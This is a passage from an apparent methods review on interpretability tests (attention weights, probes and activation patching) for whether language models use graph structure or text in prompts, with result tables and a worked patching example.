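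Researchers with access to a model's weights can look inside it. One common approach is to examine attention weights, which determine how much each token's internal state takes from those of earlier tokens. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Mechanisms Perspective*, studied these weights in a version of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned to label items in networks, such as papers and web pages. They also rearranged the links and measured the effect on accuracy:

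| Dataset | Original | Second-level neighbours swapped | First and second levels mixed | Unrelated items added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiCS | 78.6 | 78.5 | 76.7 | 70.8 |
| Pubmed | 83.7 | 83.6 | 77.0 | 78.4 |
| Amazon Ratings | 44.9 | 39.8 | 39.8 | 39.1 |
| Roman Empire | 80.9 | 79.2 | 62.9 | 57.8 |

Guan and colleagues conclude that the model makes little effective use of the links. This fits the results on WikiCS and Pubmed, where the mildest change had almost no effect. But the same change lowered accuracy by 5 points on Amazon Ratings, and accuracy on Roman Empire fell sharply once the two levels were mixed.

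The attention weights broadly agreed with these results. During training, attention from neighbours to the central item rose on the Roman Empire dataset and fell on datasets where the model used the links poorly. But items near the end of the list got much more attention than their place in the network would justify, and some positions attracted attention regardless of their content.

Attention weights also don't show what information passes between tokens. If the graph comes after the sentence, the state at "Netanyahu" in the graph can already contain information from the sentence, so the model could be using the text when it attends to that token.

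### Information that is present but unused

Researchers can also train a small program, called a probe, to recover information from a model's internal states. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the model may not use it.

Di Francesco and colleagues found that the learned vectors in their new version of G-Retriever contained information about the graph, but they found no sign that the model used it to answer. When a probe matched each vector from ExplaGraphs against 277 candidate graphs, the right graph had a median rank of 41, compared with 139 for an uninformative vector. But computing the vector from a different graph had no clear effect on accuracy, with or without the written graph in the prompt.

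### Copying internal states between runs

Activation patching tests more directly whether the model uses information, because it changes an internal state and measures the effect on the answer. The researcher runs the model on a donor prompt and saves its internal state at a chosen layer and token. The researcher then runs the model on a second prompt, the recipient, and replaces the matching state with the saved one. If the answer moves towards the donor's, the copied state contained something that affects the answer.

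*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) gives a clear example of the controls needed when copying a model's internal state from one prompt to another. The donor prompt states a constraint explicitly, and the recipient prompts include some where the constraint applies and some without it. The copied state counts as specific only if it changes the gap between two answers' log-probabilities by more than 1 where the constraint applies, which multiplies the odds by at least 2.7, and by no more than 1 where there is no constraint. Another control uses shuffled donors to check that the effect comes from the content of the right donor rather than from overwriting the recipient's state with any donor's.

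No published study seems to have applied patching to prompts with both a text and its graph. The closest is *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), in which Llama-3.1-8B must learn the links of a grid or a ring from the prompt. The experiment patches the last token's state, copying it from a clean prompt to a corrupted one, across 200 pairs of prompts. On a scale where 1 means a complete effect, patching scores 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30.

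The last figure is weak evidence of whether the model relied on the text or the graph. By layer 30 of 32, the last token's state is nearly the finished answer, so copying it would transfer that answer however the model had reached it. To compare text and graph, the researcher should copy the states of the graph's own tokens at earlier layers.

For AMR, the recipient could be a prompt in which the sentence and graph both have Netanyahu as the guest. The donor would have the same sentence with the reversed graph from the conflict test, so any difference between the internal states in the two runs comes from the roles in the graph. If m is the log-probability of "Netanyahu" minus that of "Obama" when the prompt asks for the guest, the effect of patching is

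$$E=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{recipient}}}{m_{\text{donor}}-m_{\text{recipient}}}$$

Suppose m is 5 for the recipient and 2 for the donor, so the reversed graph makes the model less confident but doesn't change its answer. If copying the states of the graph's tokens at layer 10 lowers m to 2.6, then E is 0.8, and most of the graph's effect passes through those states. For the text-first model, m would be the same with either graph, so there would be no effect to trace. This method also couldn't detect the comparing model if the disagreement didn't change its output probabilities.

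Patching has the same problems as the simpler tests. The copied states contradict the sentence, so the model may react to the contradiction as it would in a conflict test. Erasing the graph's states instead would avoid the contradiction, but the model could then switch to using the sentence, which would hide its earlier use of the graph. Either change can also produce a combination of internal states that never occurs normally. OpenAI doesn't give outsiders access to GPT-4's internal states, so they can't use patching to explain the main published results on AMR.

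### The strongest claim each test supports

The claims below assume that the experimenter has checked what each representation can answer, measured the noise between runs and used matched controls.

| Test | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Deleting one representation | The model does better or worse with it, given the rest of this prompt |
| Deleting parts of both in a grid | Either one can supply the fact when the other lacks it |
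| Replacing the graph with a list of its concepts | The relations do or don't add something beyond the concepts |
| Swapping in another example's graph | The answers depend on what this graph contains, beyond the effect of having any graph |
| Making the text and graph disagree | The model follows one more often when they conflict |
| Training separate models with and without the graph | A model can or can't learn the task equally well without it |
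| Checking the written reasoning | The model can describe the graph correctly |
| Measuring attention | Information can pass from the graph's tokens to others |
| Training a probe | The internal states contain the information |
| Activation patching | The copied states affect the answer in the altered run |
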